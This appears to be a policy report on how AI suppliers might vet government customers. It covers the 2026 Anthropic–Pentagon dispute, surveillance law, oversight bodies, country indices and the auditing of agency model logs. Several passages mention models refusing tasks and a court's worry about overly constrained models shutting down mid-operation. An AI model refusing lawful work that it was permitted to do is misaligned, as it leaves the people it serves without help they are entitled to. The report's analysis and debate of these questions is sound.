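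Most of an AI supplier's exposure under these laws depends on whether they allow liability for aiding and abetting. Suppliers don't commit torture themselves, so if the laws don't allow it, a victim would have to prove a conspiracy like CACI's. Even if they do, the victim would still have to show that the supplier knew what its help was for and that enough of its conduct took place in the United States.

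If our interior ministry used the phone-search tool to find an activist and then tortured him, he might have a claim of this kind against an American developer. An activist whose phone the ministry only searched almost certainly would not, because the Alien Tort Statute does not cover unlawful searches. Americans cannot sue under the statute, so it does not help the people Anthropic's surveillance ban was meant to protect.

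These cases also affect how a supplier handles what it learns. If liability depends on knowledge, a file showing that the supplier recorded credible reports of torture before signing the contract would be strong evidence for the victim. It is still safer to investigate and act on the findings, though some lawyers may prefer not to look. Journalists may publish the same reports, and a court may ask why the company ignored them.

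The $42 million award is roughly one per cent of the "multiple billions" that Anthropic feared losing, if that phrase means about $4 billion. The comparison is crude because it sets a court award against a company's forecast. But in 2026 an American developer had much more to fear from refusing the Pentagon than from supplying it. A developer that refused our interior ministry would normally lose only the contract, because few foreign governments can shut an American company out of its home market.

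### Should a company judge a government at all?

Hegseth's main objection to Anthropic was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". The appeals court majority took a similar view of who should weigh the risks of military AI, saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

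This is a good argument against letting a company run military operations, but a weaker one for requiring a company to sell. An election gives a government authority over its army, but not a claim on every product the army wants to use. Congress lets the government compel suppliers in some circumstances, through the Defense Production Act, but Hegseth chose the designation instead. Even Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeal, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

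Thayer objects to a supplier that sells a product the military relies on and then keeps control over lawful uses of it. The appeals court majority shared this concern. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Michael said that Anthropic proposed in December that officials call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If so, it was a bad proposal, because an officer facing a missile attack shouldn't have to wait for the company to answer the phone.

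Part of this objection doesn't apply to Claude, because Anthropic could not shut it down once it was deployed. Claude can still refuse a task, but the Pentagon can reject a version that refuses too much in testing. At the May hearing, Katsas also worried that Claude was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is unpredictable, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. That unpredictability is a reason to test models carefully and keep a second supplier, whatever limits the first one sets.

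Hegseth also implied that refusing was pointless when he mentioned his many other vendors, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. OpenAI signed its classified agreement within hours of the blacklisting, and the recordings that Microsoft stopped hosting for Unit 8200 were reportedly due to move to Amazon. If another company supplies the same thing a day later, the people under surveillance gain nothing, and the agency may end up with a supplier that asks fewer questions.

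How much a refusal achieves depends on how good the substitute is and how soon it arrives. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests it was not easy to replace. A refusal can also change what rivals agree to. OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences on surveillance to their agreement after a public outcry that might never have happened if Anthropic had signed quietly. Our interior ministry, however, may not need the best model to search phones, and could download an older one that no supplier can withdraw.

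The argument also excuses too much, because each of four developers can point to the other three until none of them is responsible for anything. It is right that one company's refusal probably won't achieve much, but that is a poor reason for the company to take part.

On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that he had plenty of other vendors, and three days later he accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The first claim undercuts the second, because a company that the Pentagon can easily replace has no veto. If Anthropic did have a veto, its refusal was not pointless. Both claims can be partly true at different times, because an army may depend on a supplier this month and have replaced it by next year. A supplier therefore has good reason to settle its limits before anyone depends on the product, and to help with the transition if it leaves.

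Anthropic's defenders argue first that a company should be free to decline a sale. Lin's ruling treats this freedom as mutual, since the Pentagon could choose another vendor and the company could offer to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that trust in the independence of American technology companies is critical to the country's ambition to lead the world in AI. A foreign ministry might well hesitate to buy from a company whose own government can punish it for refusing a sale. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

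Amodei argued more from knowledge of the product. In a January email he told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", and were not an attempt to second-guess its expertise in running operations. This argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, because a general should listen if the maker says its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer.

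It is less persuasive for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a fault in the product. But the company worried more that the model would work very well and that the law had not caught up. Engineers have no special authority on that subject. The obvious answer is that Congress should update the law, and that a company's contract is a poor substitute because it binds only one agency and the public may never see it.

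Still, a company that declines to help with a lawful programme does not change the law or stop the programme. The agency can hire someone else, and Congress can take as long as it likes to decide. The company goes too far if it uses its position to control unrelated decisions, for example by threatening to withdraw a logistics tool unless the army changes its detention policy. Anthropic's two bans covered uses of its own model, and the company accepted that everything else was for the Pentagon to decide.

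Those bans concerned uses, whereas governance due diligence judges the agency itself. Doing that to an elected government with working courts is more presumptuous than banning particular uses, and a supplier should give such a government considerable deference. The democratic objection is much weaker when the customer is a ministry of a government nobody can vote out. It would be strongest if every frontier developer refused the same elected government together, because a handful of companies could then block what voters had chosen, but in 2026 three of the four signed.

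## Assessing an agency's legal limits and outside oversight in late 2026

A supplier examining an agency can start with the law, because most of it is public and a local lawyer can read it in a few days. The lawyer needs to find out what authority the agency has for the planned use, what the law leaves open, who interprets it, and how much of it the executive could change alone.

### Legal limits in four steps

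Public bodies generally need a legal basis for what they do, so the supplier should ask which provision allows this particular use. A ministry that answers "national security" has not named a provision. The provision also determines which other rules apply. In the United States, military operations mostly fall under Title 10 of the federal code, while covert action and much intelligence gathering fall under Title 50. Legal scholars cited by Nolan say the two can look very similar in practice, and the Defense Intelligence Agency does some of each. A contract that excludes Title 50 work could therefore still let that agency's analysts use a model to analyze purchased data under Title 10.

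The next step is to look for what the law leaves open. Gaps are harder to find than exceptions, which are written down. Surveillance laws tend to regulate methods, such as intercepting a call or seizing a phone, and may not cover a newer way of getting the same information. Many also regulate how an agency collects data but barely regulate what it does with the data afterwards, which is where a model makes the most difference. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Nolan that no US law currently stops an agency from running AI over the data it buys, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

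The supplier needs to know who interprets the agency's legal limits and whether anyone outside the government can read that interpretation. A published court judgment gives the most assurance. A memo from the agency's own lawyers gives much less, and a secret memo less still, because people who would disagree with it won't know to object.

AI developers have recently dealt with secret rules. In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to write a framework for testing new models. Developers would give the government access to the models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) reported in August that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. The government had not published which capabilities would bring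 a model under review, when the 30 days would start, or how a developer could appeal. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models, and the criteria for choosing them were also unpublished.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since publishing a test for dangerous hacking skills would help people evade it. But export-control rules have for decades included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, so a developer can formally decline to take part. That same summer, however, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. Anyone who read only the order disclaiming licensing would have badly underestimated the government's power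 over developers. A supplier that reads only a foreign security service's public rules could likewise underestimate the service's power over citizens.

The last step is to rank the rules by how hard they are to change.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it | What slows them down |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature, usually with the executive's consent | Votes, debate and publicity |
| Regulation | The agency that issued it | In the US, usually public notice and comment, with exemptions for military matters |
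| Executive order or department directive | The president or the head of the department | A signature |
| Internal policy | The agency's managers | Very little, and they may never announce the change |

Constitutional rights rank above all four, as far as courts enforce them. The order is only a rough guide. Some statutes expire, like the American law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, which Congress renewed in 2024 for two years. Others let an official quickly waive their limits. In a country where one party controls parliament and follows its leader, a statute may be barely harder to change than a memo. For our interior ministry, the supplier could look up how long the last three amendments to the surveillance law took and whether any opposition amendment passed.

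### Bought location data, worked through

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, is an example of how the four steps work. In 2025 it gave the surveillance company Penlink a no-bid contract that included licences for a location-tracking product, Webloc, according to Senator Van Hollen's office. The system uses commercial data from hundreds of millions of phones, according to a 404 Media description carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. An officer can pick a city block, see which phones were there and trace them to their owners' homes or workplaces.

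If a developer supplied ICE with a model to work with this data, an officer could ask it which phones are at a particular church on Sunday mornings and where those phones are overnight.

ICE's lawyers would presumably cite its broad authority to enforce immigration law. The nearest constitutional limit is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But in that case the government compelled the company to hand over the data, and government lawyers can argue that buying data on the open market is different. A 1986 statute restricts what phone companies may give the government, but it was not written for brokers who collect locations from apps. The E-Government Act of 2002 generally requires an agency to assess the privacy risks before it buys technology that handles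 personal data. None of these clearly requires a judge to approve the officer's question about the church.

ICE concluded in an internal legal analysis that it can search such data without a warrant. The public knows about the analysis only because someone shared it with 404 Media. A developer that had relied on press coverage of *Carpenter* would have wrongly concluded that ICE believed it needed a warrant.

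The programme's history shows how weakly an internal policy can limit an agency. In September 2023 the department's inspector general reported that ICE and two sister agencies had not followed privacy policies or written adequate rules before using bought location data. The Daily Beast reports that one official had used the data to track co-workers. ICE ended the programme that year, according to a letter to the inspector general from Wyden (2026) and other lawmakers. In January 2024 it said it had stopped buying the data, and the next year it started again. No statute had to change for ICE to stop or resume the purchases.

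The lawmakers say that the inspector general found the earlier purchases illegal. That is a fair description, because the agency skipped a required privacy assessment. But the agency could fix that by writing the missing assessment and rules, and it would still not need a warrant.

Before supplying the model, a developer would want to see:

- the provision ICE relies on for buying the data, and the one it relies on for analysing it;
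- the legal analysis on warrants, or a summary, and whether anyone outside ICE has approved it;
- the privacy assessment for Webloc, and a new one covering the model;
- a written policy on who may search, for which offences, and how long ICE keeps the results;
- the contract with the data broker, including where the data comes from;
- the inspector general's 2023 recommendations, and what ICE did about each one.

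ICE may not have the policy, since the lawmakers complained in March 2026 that the department had still not adopted one for commercial data. If they are right, ICE has yet to write the main limits that would apply to the church question, and it could later drop them. A contract term such as OpenAI's sentence on purchased data would then impose a limit that no statute imposes.

### Judging an oversight body by its powers

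Nearly every government can name an oversight body. To judge whether that body can constrain an agency, a supplier can ask who appoints and removes its head, whether it can see classified systems, how many staff it has, whether it can stop a practice, and whether it has ever done so. Our interior ministry, for example, might name a police ombudsman whom the minister appoints and can dismiss, and whose four staff have no security clearance.

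| Body | Appointment and removal | Access to classified material | Power to stop a practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general of a US cabinet department | President appoints with Senate consent, and can remove after notifying Congress | Broad, with exceptions | None; investigates, recommends and reports |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | President appoints with Senate consent; removal is in dispute | Yes | None; reviews and advises |
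| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | Chief Justice picks sitting federal judges | Yes | Yes, for surveillance that needs its approval |
| Congressional committees (US) | Party leaders choose elected members | Yes for the intelligence committees, if agencies keep them informed | Yes, through laws and budgets |
| Homeland security civil-rights office (US) | President appoints its head | Depends largely on the department | None; investigates complaints and advises |
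| Judicial commissioners (UK) | Prime minister appoints on senior judges' recommendation; removal usually needs a vote of both Houses of Parliament | Yes | Yes, by refusing warrants |

Few of the American oversight bodies can order an agency to stop. Most need someone else, such as a minister, a judge or a newspaper, to be willing to act on what they find. That can work well, as it did when ICE ended its first location programme.

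Members of independent bodies also have less legal protection from removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not limit the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies now likely serve at the president's pleasure. The court did not define the limits of the executive power that brings an official under this rule, so bodies that only investigate and advise may still be able to argue that it does not cover their members. A supplier should no longer treat a fixed term in an American statute as good evidence of independence.

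Courts still enforce some limits on firing officials. On 10 November 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in *Abramowitz v. Lake* (Pillard, 2026) that the agency running Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster, could not dismiss the broadcaster's director by itself. Congress had given a separate board the final say, and the court found this arrangement constitutional. The case concerned a news service, but it suggests that Congress can still protect some officials by requiring a second body to agree to their dismissal.

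### Inspectors general after the removals

Inspectors general are the American watchdogs most likely to look inside an agency that uses AI. Federal statutes establish 70 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The 1978 act that covers most of them lets them see agency records, subpoena documents and hire their own staff. They report to both Congress and the head of the agency. The president appoints half of them, and agency heads appoint the other half to oversee their own agencies.

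Trump fired 17 inspectors general in the first week of his second term. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and he gave neither. Government Executive (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued. Part of her reasoning, according to CBS News, was that Trump could send the notice and fire them again a month later. The notice requirement is a statute, at the top of the ranking above, yet breaking it had almost no consequences for the president. The ranking measures how hard a rule is to change, so a supplier has to assess separately what happens to someone who ignores it.

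By the end of 2025, more than 55% of presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. In August 2026, NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* listed the State Department among several agencies whose inspector general's office still had no Senate-confirmed head. The State Department office's auditors had counted the unreviewed allegations against Israeli units.

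Many of the replacement inspectors general have been political. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026) describes one, a former congressman, who spent weeks praising the president and attacking a rival governor. The newest nominees look better. Government Executive's *Newest inspector general nominees show shift from overtly political backgrounds* (2026) examined three in May, at least two of whom had worked in a watchdog office. Mark Greenblatt, whom Trump had fired as the Interior Department's inspector general, called the nominee for the same post at the Justice Department "a home run".

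*Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, reports that inspectors general at the cabinet departments issued on average 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in 2020 to 2024. By the end of May, the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at Treasury, Education and Housing, also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, all above 50%. These counts don't measure the quality of the reports, but the match between staff cuts and falls in investigative reports is unlikely to be a coincidence.

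A supplier can learn little about a particular customer from averages, so one selling to ICE would look at the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Joseph Cuffari. He kept his post when other inspectors general were removed in 2025, but on 2 March 2026 his office told Congress that the department was hindering its work. The law gives the office access to all the department's records with only two exceptions. Its complaints included stalled investigations and lost access to databases that its staff had long used. The department said it requires a memo setting out an inquiry's scope when the office wants access to classified databases.

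The homeland security secretary can also legally halt the inspector general's inquiries on grounds such as national security. No secretary had used this power by early 2026, and if one does, the inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days. But the department's general counsel had reminded Cuffari's office of the power, according to a letter from Senator Duckworth. The reminder may have been routine, but it would also be an easy way to make an auditor hesitate. The defence secretary has a similar power over the Pentagon's inspector general, so suppliers to the military should ask about it too.

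Even when auditors can see secret material, they may be unable to act on it. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that after Cuffari's staff tested airport security, the department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 people, including three members of Congress and two of the inspector general's own employees. The Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, could not see the report, and the recommendations stayed unresolved. If an inspector general found that ICE was misusing a model, the department could restrict that finding in the same way, and the model's supplier would probably not be allowed to see it.

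Cuffari's office still functions. It complained to Congress in writing about its own department, which a captured watchdog would not do. In February, Cuffari (2026) told senators that an audit would address several questions they had sent him. On average, Congress has also declined to cut inspectors general's funding since fiscal 2024, although the administration has repeatedly asked it to. A supplier could reasonably treat the office's oversight as real but slow. The office's report for the second half of fiscal 2025 took nine months to reach the public, partly because of government shutdowns, and a supplier that waits for such reports will learn about misuse long after it happens.

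### The privacy board, the surveillance court and Congress

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes, and its members can read classified files. It cannot end a programme, but in a 2014 report it concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the practice the next year.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members to do business. Early in 2025 Trump fired two Democratic members while a third was already due to leave, which left one Republican, Beth Williams. According to The Record, the board cannot open or close projects with so few members, though staff may continue work it had already approved. A trial judge ordered the two members' reinstatement in May 2025, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States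 Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court later put the appeal on hold until the *Slaughter* ruling (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The dispute apparently remained open in November 2026, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the court to side with the board.

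The board has kept publishing, and in April 2026 its staff issued a report on Section 702, the law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, including messages they exchange with Americans. The staff praised the programme and warned that searching too little for Americans' information could let threats through. Critics quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said the report was the work of one member who favours the administration. The board replied that it followed rules it had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum. Although the staff may well be right about Section 702, a supplier can't use the report as evidence of independent oversight, because nobody on the board was in a position to dissent.

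The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is in better shape. The Chief Justice chooses its members from federal judges with life tenure, so the president can't fire them. The court hears mostly from the government, in secret, but it has ruled against the government. In 2011 it found that part of the NSA's collection of internet messages violated the Fourth Amendment, and the NSA changed its methods.

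Some evidence also suggests that outside pressure changes what officials do under Section 702. The FBI has admitted improperly searching the data for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and people involved in the January 2021 Capitol riot. In 2023 it made more than 57,000 searches for information on Americans. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, and the bureau made 5,518 searches that year and 7,413 in 2025. These figures come from the intelligence agencies, and fewer searches don't necessarily mean fewer improper ones. Still, a drop of that size suggests that rules backed by outside reviewers can restrain an agency.

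ICE doesn't need the surveillance court's approval to buy location data, so none of this helps with that data. A supplier told that a court oversees an agency's surveillance should ask which kinds of surveillance the court oversees.

Congress can stop almost anything an agency does by changing the law or withholding money, but it has trouble finding out what agencies are doing. After the press reported the Penlink contract, Senator Wyden's office asked ICE for a briefing, which ICE scheduled for 10 February 2026 and cancelled the day before without explanation, according to Common Dreams. Members of the minority party can ask questions, but they usually can't issue a subpoena without the majority. That will change for Democrats in January, when they take control after their gains in the November midterms. An agency may then face much closer scrutiny even if its statutes stay the same.

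Congress also relies on the Government Accountability Office, whose auditors exposed the failures in monitoring American arms. Its leadership is unsettled. Heckman (2026) reports in *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress* that the president's nominee may not be confirmed before the new Congress begins.

Someone whom ICE had tracked by mistake would naturally complain to the Homeland Security Department's Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties. In March 2025 the department moved to eliminate nearly all of the office's jobs. Advocacy groups sued, and the department then said it would continue the work the law requires. An office can remain on an organisation chart with almost no staff, so a supplier should ask how many investigators it has and how many complaints it closed this year.

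### Britain's judicial commissioners

Britain's main check comes before surveillance begins. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister who approves a warrant to intercept someone's communications must normally get a judicial commissioner to approve it too. The commissioners are current or former senior judges who serve three-year terms, and the prime minister can't simply dismiss one for refusing a warrant. In an urgent case, officials may start without a commissioner's approval, but a commissioner must review the warrant within three working days and can order officials to destroy what they collected.

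The Act also covers large datasets that the intelligence services buy. If MI5, the domestic security service, acquired the movements of millions of phones, it would generally need a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to keep and examine them. A 2024 amendment created a lighter procedure for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but detailed records of where people sleep should not qualify. So a developer asked to supply the same phone-tracking model to MI5 could generally expect a judge to review whether the agency may keep and examine the data, whereas at ICE only the agency's own lawyers would review this.

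However, these rules on bulk datasets bind the intelligence services and not the police. A British police force that bought location data would have to comply with data protection and human rights law, but it would not need a commissioner's approval under this part of the Act. A supplier that had checked the rules for MI5 would therefore still need to check those for the police before selling to a police force.

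Commissioners have used their power, but their best-known case also shows its limits. In 2019 the head commissioner found that MI5 had been holding intercepted data unlawfully, without proper controls on copying and deletion, and said he would need more persuasion than usual before approving its warrants. But people inside MI5 had known about the problem for years before they told him, and during that time the commissioners had approved warrants on the assumption that the safeguards worked. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 and the Home Office had acted unlawfully.

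The commissioners review a minister's decision much as a court would, asking whether it was lawful and proportionate. They refuse very few warrants but, as with the Leahy laws, the low refusal rate proves little by itself. A commissioner does see the application before anyone's phone is tapped, whereas an American inspector general usually gets involved afterwards.

### What country scores can add

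NSO Group based the first stage of its vetting on scores from published indices, and they did not prevent the misuse of Pegasus. Such indices are tempting because a compliance officer can look up 30 countries in a morning, whereas the inquiries above could take weeks for each agency.

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks several thousand experts to rate aspects of how each country is governed and combines their answers with a statistical model. Its best-known index measures liberal democracy, including fair elections and limits on the executive. The World Justice Project, an American organisation, scores the rule of law using household surveys and questionnaires for lawyers and other experts. Transparency International's Government Defence Integrity Index is the closest of the three to an assessment of a single agency. Its assessors examine the risk of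 corruption in a country's defence institutions, including how well parliament scrutinises them. The index does not cover police, and a low risk of corruption does not rule out other abuses, such as the army spying on the opposition.

The World Justice Project gave the United States 0.70 out of 1 and Britain 0.78 in its 2024 index. The index doesn't measure Britain's stronger check on intelligence warrants, though the higher score is consistent with it. The score averages eight subjects, including civil justice and how well regulators enforce their rules, so reliable contract courts can offset weak oversight. Between the 2024 and 2025 editions, Trump fired 17 inspectors general and left the privacy board without a quorum. Those were among the year's most important events for a supplier to ICE, but the American score fell only to 0.68.

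A country score also doesn't distinguish between agencies. The NSA needs a court's approval for some of its surveillance, while ICE buys phone locations on the advice of its own lawyers, but both get the same American score. The indices don't mainly measure how a government treats people outside its borders, who are usually the targets of an intelligence service. A country can hold fair elections and have independent courts while its army records the calls of people who can't vote there or easily sue in its courts.

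The component scores are more useful than the average. V-Dem publishes separate measures of how far the courts and the legislature constrain the executive, and the World Justice Project scores constraints on government power separately from civil justice. A supplier could read those for our interior ministry's country and ignore the average. A sharp fall in any of them between two editions is a good reason to reopen a file. A high score is not a good reason to close one, because a supplier assessing interior ministries in countries that score 0.55 and 0.75 still has to ask both for the surveillance statute and the name of the judge who approves the searches.

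## Assessing an agency's audit capacity and leadership in late 2026

A ministry may be unable to say what its officers asked a model last month, even if it operates under a strict surveillance law and an independent judge.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose an activist complains that our interior ministry searched her phone because of her politics. An auditor who takes up the complaint needs five things.

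| What the audit needs | What a supplier can ask the agency | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Does the log keep the request, the files searched, the answer, and any steps the model took by itself? | The log covers only flagged requests, or an integrator holds it |
| Retention | How long does the agency keep the log? | The agency deletes it before anyone complains |
| Identity of users | Does each officer sign in individually and enter a case or warrant number? | A whole squad shares one account |
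| Outside access | Who can read the log without asking the officers' own commanders? | The auditor needs permission from the unit under investigation |
| Skilled staff | Who has read such logs before, and how much time do they have for it? | Only the supplier's engineers understand the format |

An agency can have most of these and still fail. For example, NSO Group's tamper-proof log has limited use because NSO needs the customer's permission to read it. AWS stores prompts for up to 30 days, which may be long enough to catch a hacker but is far too short for an inspector general whose reports can take nine months. An agency that expects audits would have to keep its own copy for much longer.

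Keeping the log for a long time is also dangerous, because a log of every search lists everyone the police have taken an interest in. A court or data-protection authority, rather than the ministry, could hold it.

Published guidance helps with part of the auditor's work. INTOSAI Journal's *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* describes a framework covering governance, data, performance and monitoring, with questions that auditors who aren't AI experts can ask. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain have jointly written a white paper on auditing machine-learning algorithms. Both documents mainly help an auditor judge a system, for example whether the phone-search tool misreads slang, and help less with the misuse of an accurate tool, such as an officer looking up his ex-wife.

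A supplier can test all five items with a rehearsal. It picks a search from last month, or a dummy search if the real ones are secret, and asks the agency to show who ran it, under what authority, and what results it returned. If the agency needs three weeks and a call to its contractor to answer, it will probably need at least as much time and help to investigate a real complaint.

### Twenty reviewers and a million requests

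Someone also has to choose which records to read. The figures in this example are invented.

Suppose an agency's staff send a model a million requests a day, and twenty reviewers each read 30 of them, picked at random, for a total of 600, or 0.06%. If 100 of the million requests are abusive, the chance that the reviewers read at least one of them that day is 1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰, or about 6%. If 1,000 are abusive, the chance is about 45%.

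Hiring more reviewers would be an expensive solution, because the agency would need nearly 1,000 to have a 95% chance of reading at least one of the 100 abusive requests. Reviewing over a longer period helps more. If the abuse continues at 100 requests a day, the original 20 reviewers have about an 83% chance of reading at least one within 30 days. But on average they would read only about two of the 3,000, and might well dismiss those as isolated mistakes.

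An automated filter makes reviewers more likely to catch abuse because it lets them concentrate on suspicious requests. Suppose it flags 60 of the 100 abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The reviewers then have about 1,060 flagged requests and can read more than half of them.

| How the reviewers choose 600 requests | Abusive requests they can expect to read | Chance of reading at least one |
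|---|---|---|
| At random, 100 abusive | 0.06 | 6% |
| At random, 1,000 abusive | 0.6 | 45% |
| From a filter that flags 60 of 100 abusive requests and 0.1% of ordinary ones | 34 | Almost 100% |
| From a filter that flags 60 of 100 abusive requests and 1% of ordinary ones | 3.6 | 98% |
| From a filter that flags none of the abusive requests | 0 | 0% |

The case in the last row is a real danger because a filter often can't tell a lawful request from an abusive one by its wording, so the agency should keep some random checks. If the reviewers in the third row spent 100 of their 600 readings on a random sample, they would still find about 28 flagged abuses a day. If an unflagged kind of abuse ran at 100 requests a day, the random sample would have only a 1% chance of catching it on any one day, but about a 92% chance over 250 working days.

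All these figures assume that reviewers recognise abuse when they read it, but whether a request is abusive often depends on whether the officer had a warrant. If officers must enter a warrant number, a computer can check all one million requests against the court's list, and reviewers can start with those that don't match. An officer could still enter a real warrant from another case. Even so, a supplier will learn more by asking how the agency selects requests for review than by asking how many reviewers it has.

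### What American civilian agencies disclose

American civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, so a supplier can check some of their record-keeping from outside. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists these practices, including testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop's list doesn't include a log of who asked what, so an agency could apparently meet every requirement on it and still fail the rehearsal.

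Agencies' documented compliance has been poor. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 agencies in 2025. The agencies labelled 445 of these high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required risk information.

Agencies began publishing these inventories in January, before the deadline, and some have since filled the gaps. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk sections for all 90 of its operating high-impact tools. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. But the departments of Justice and Homeland Security had neither posted an update nor answered FedScoop's questions. A shutdown that limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days partly excuses it, though OMB had given agencies a year's notice. Earlier in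 2026, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*.

An agency can also escape the rules by relabelling a tool. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine in Justice Department law enforcement. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports 110 entries in a new category for uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Some of these may be among the 32. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called the definition "extremely narrow". If our ministry's officer reads a model's summary of a phone's contents and then arrests its owner, he can say that the summary was only one of his reasons.

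These problems began before the Trump administration. Under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting people's rights or safety, then cut the share to 20%, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules* reports that a 2023 GAO review found that 15 agencies needed to correct their AI inventories and 12 had not met other AI requirements.

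An empty field in an inventory doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs might be taking as much care as before while publishing less. An agency can also produce a tidy inventory without examining its AI uses carefully. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, but in September its inspector general said the agency needed better classifications and a board to govern AI (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

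The inventory system is poorly suited to general-purpose chatbots. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. A single inventory entry may therefore cover all the ways those employees use a chatbot.

The inventories are least useful for assessing the agencies that most concern suppliers. The consolidated list omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also exempts them from the requirement that civilian agencies certify their use of common commercial AI products. The Justice Department said in its *AI Inventory* (2025) that it had withheld some sensitive law-enforcement information, though it preferred releasing partial entries to omitting them.

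### The Pentagon's own checks

A supplier assessing the Pentagon has to rely on auditors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, reports that the department had 378 AI uses in February. The department calls its approach to making them safe and lawful "Responsible AI", and its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office oversees this work.

That office had filled three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts by February, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The armed services and defence agencies do most of the practical work themselves, but the council that is supposed to coordinate that work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations,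 on the council's role and on staffing.

GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In three cases, respondents weren't sure that anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten chosen cases can't establish how common this is across the department, but they show that a supplier should ask the unit that will use the model about monitoring, because headquarters may not know the answer.

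In August 2025 the department moved the oversight office from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who later pressed Anthropic to drop its limits. One official can both promote AI and supervise its safety, but a supplier should ask who else would hear about a problem if Michael preferred not to pursue it.

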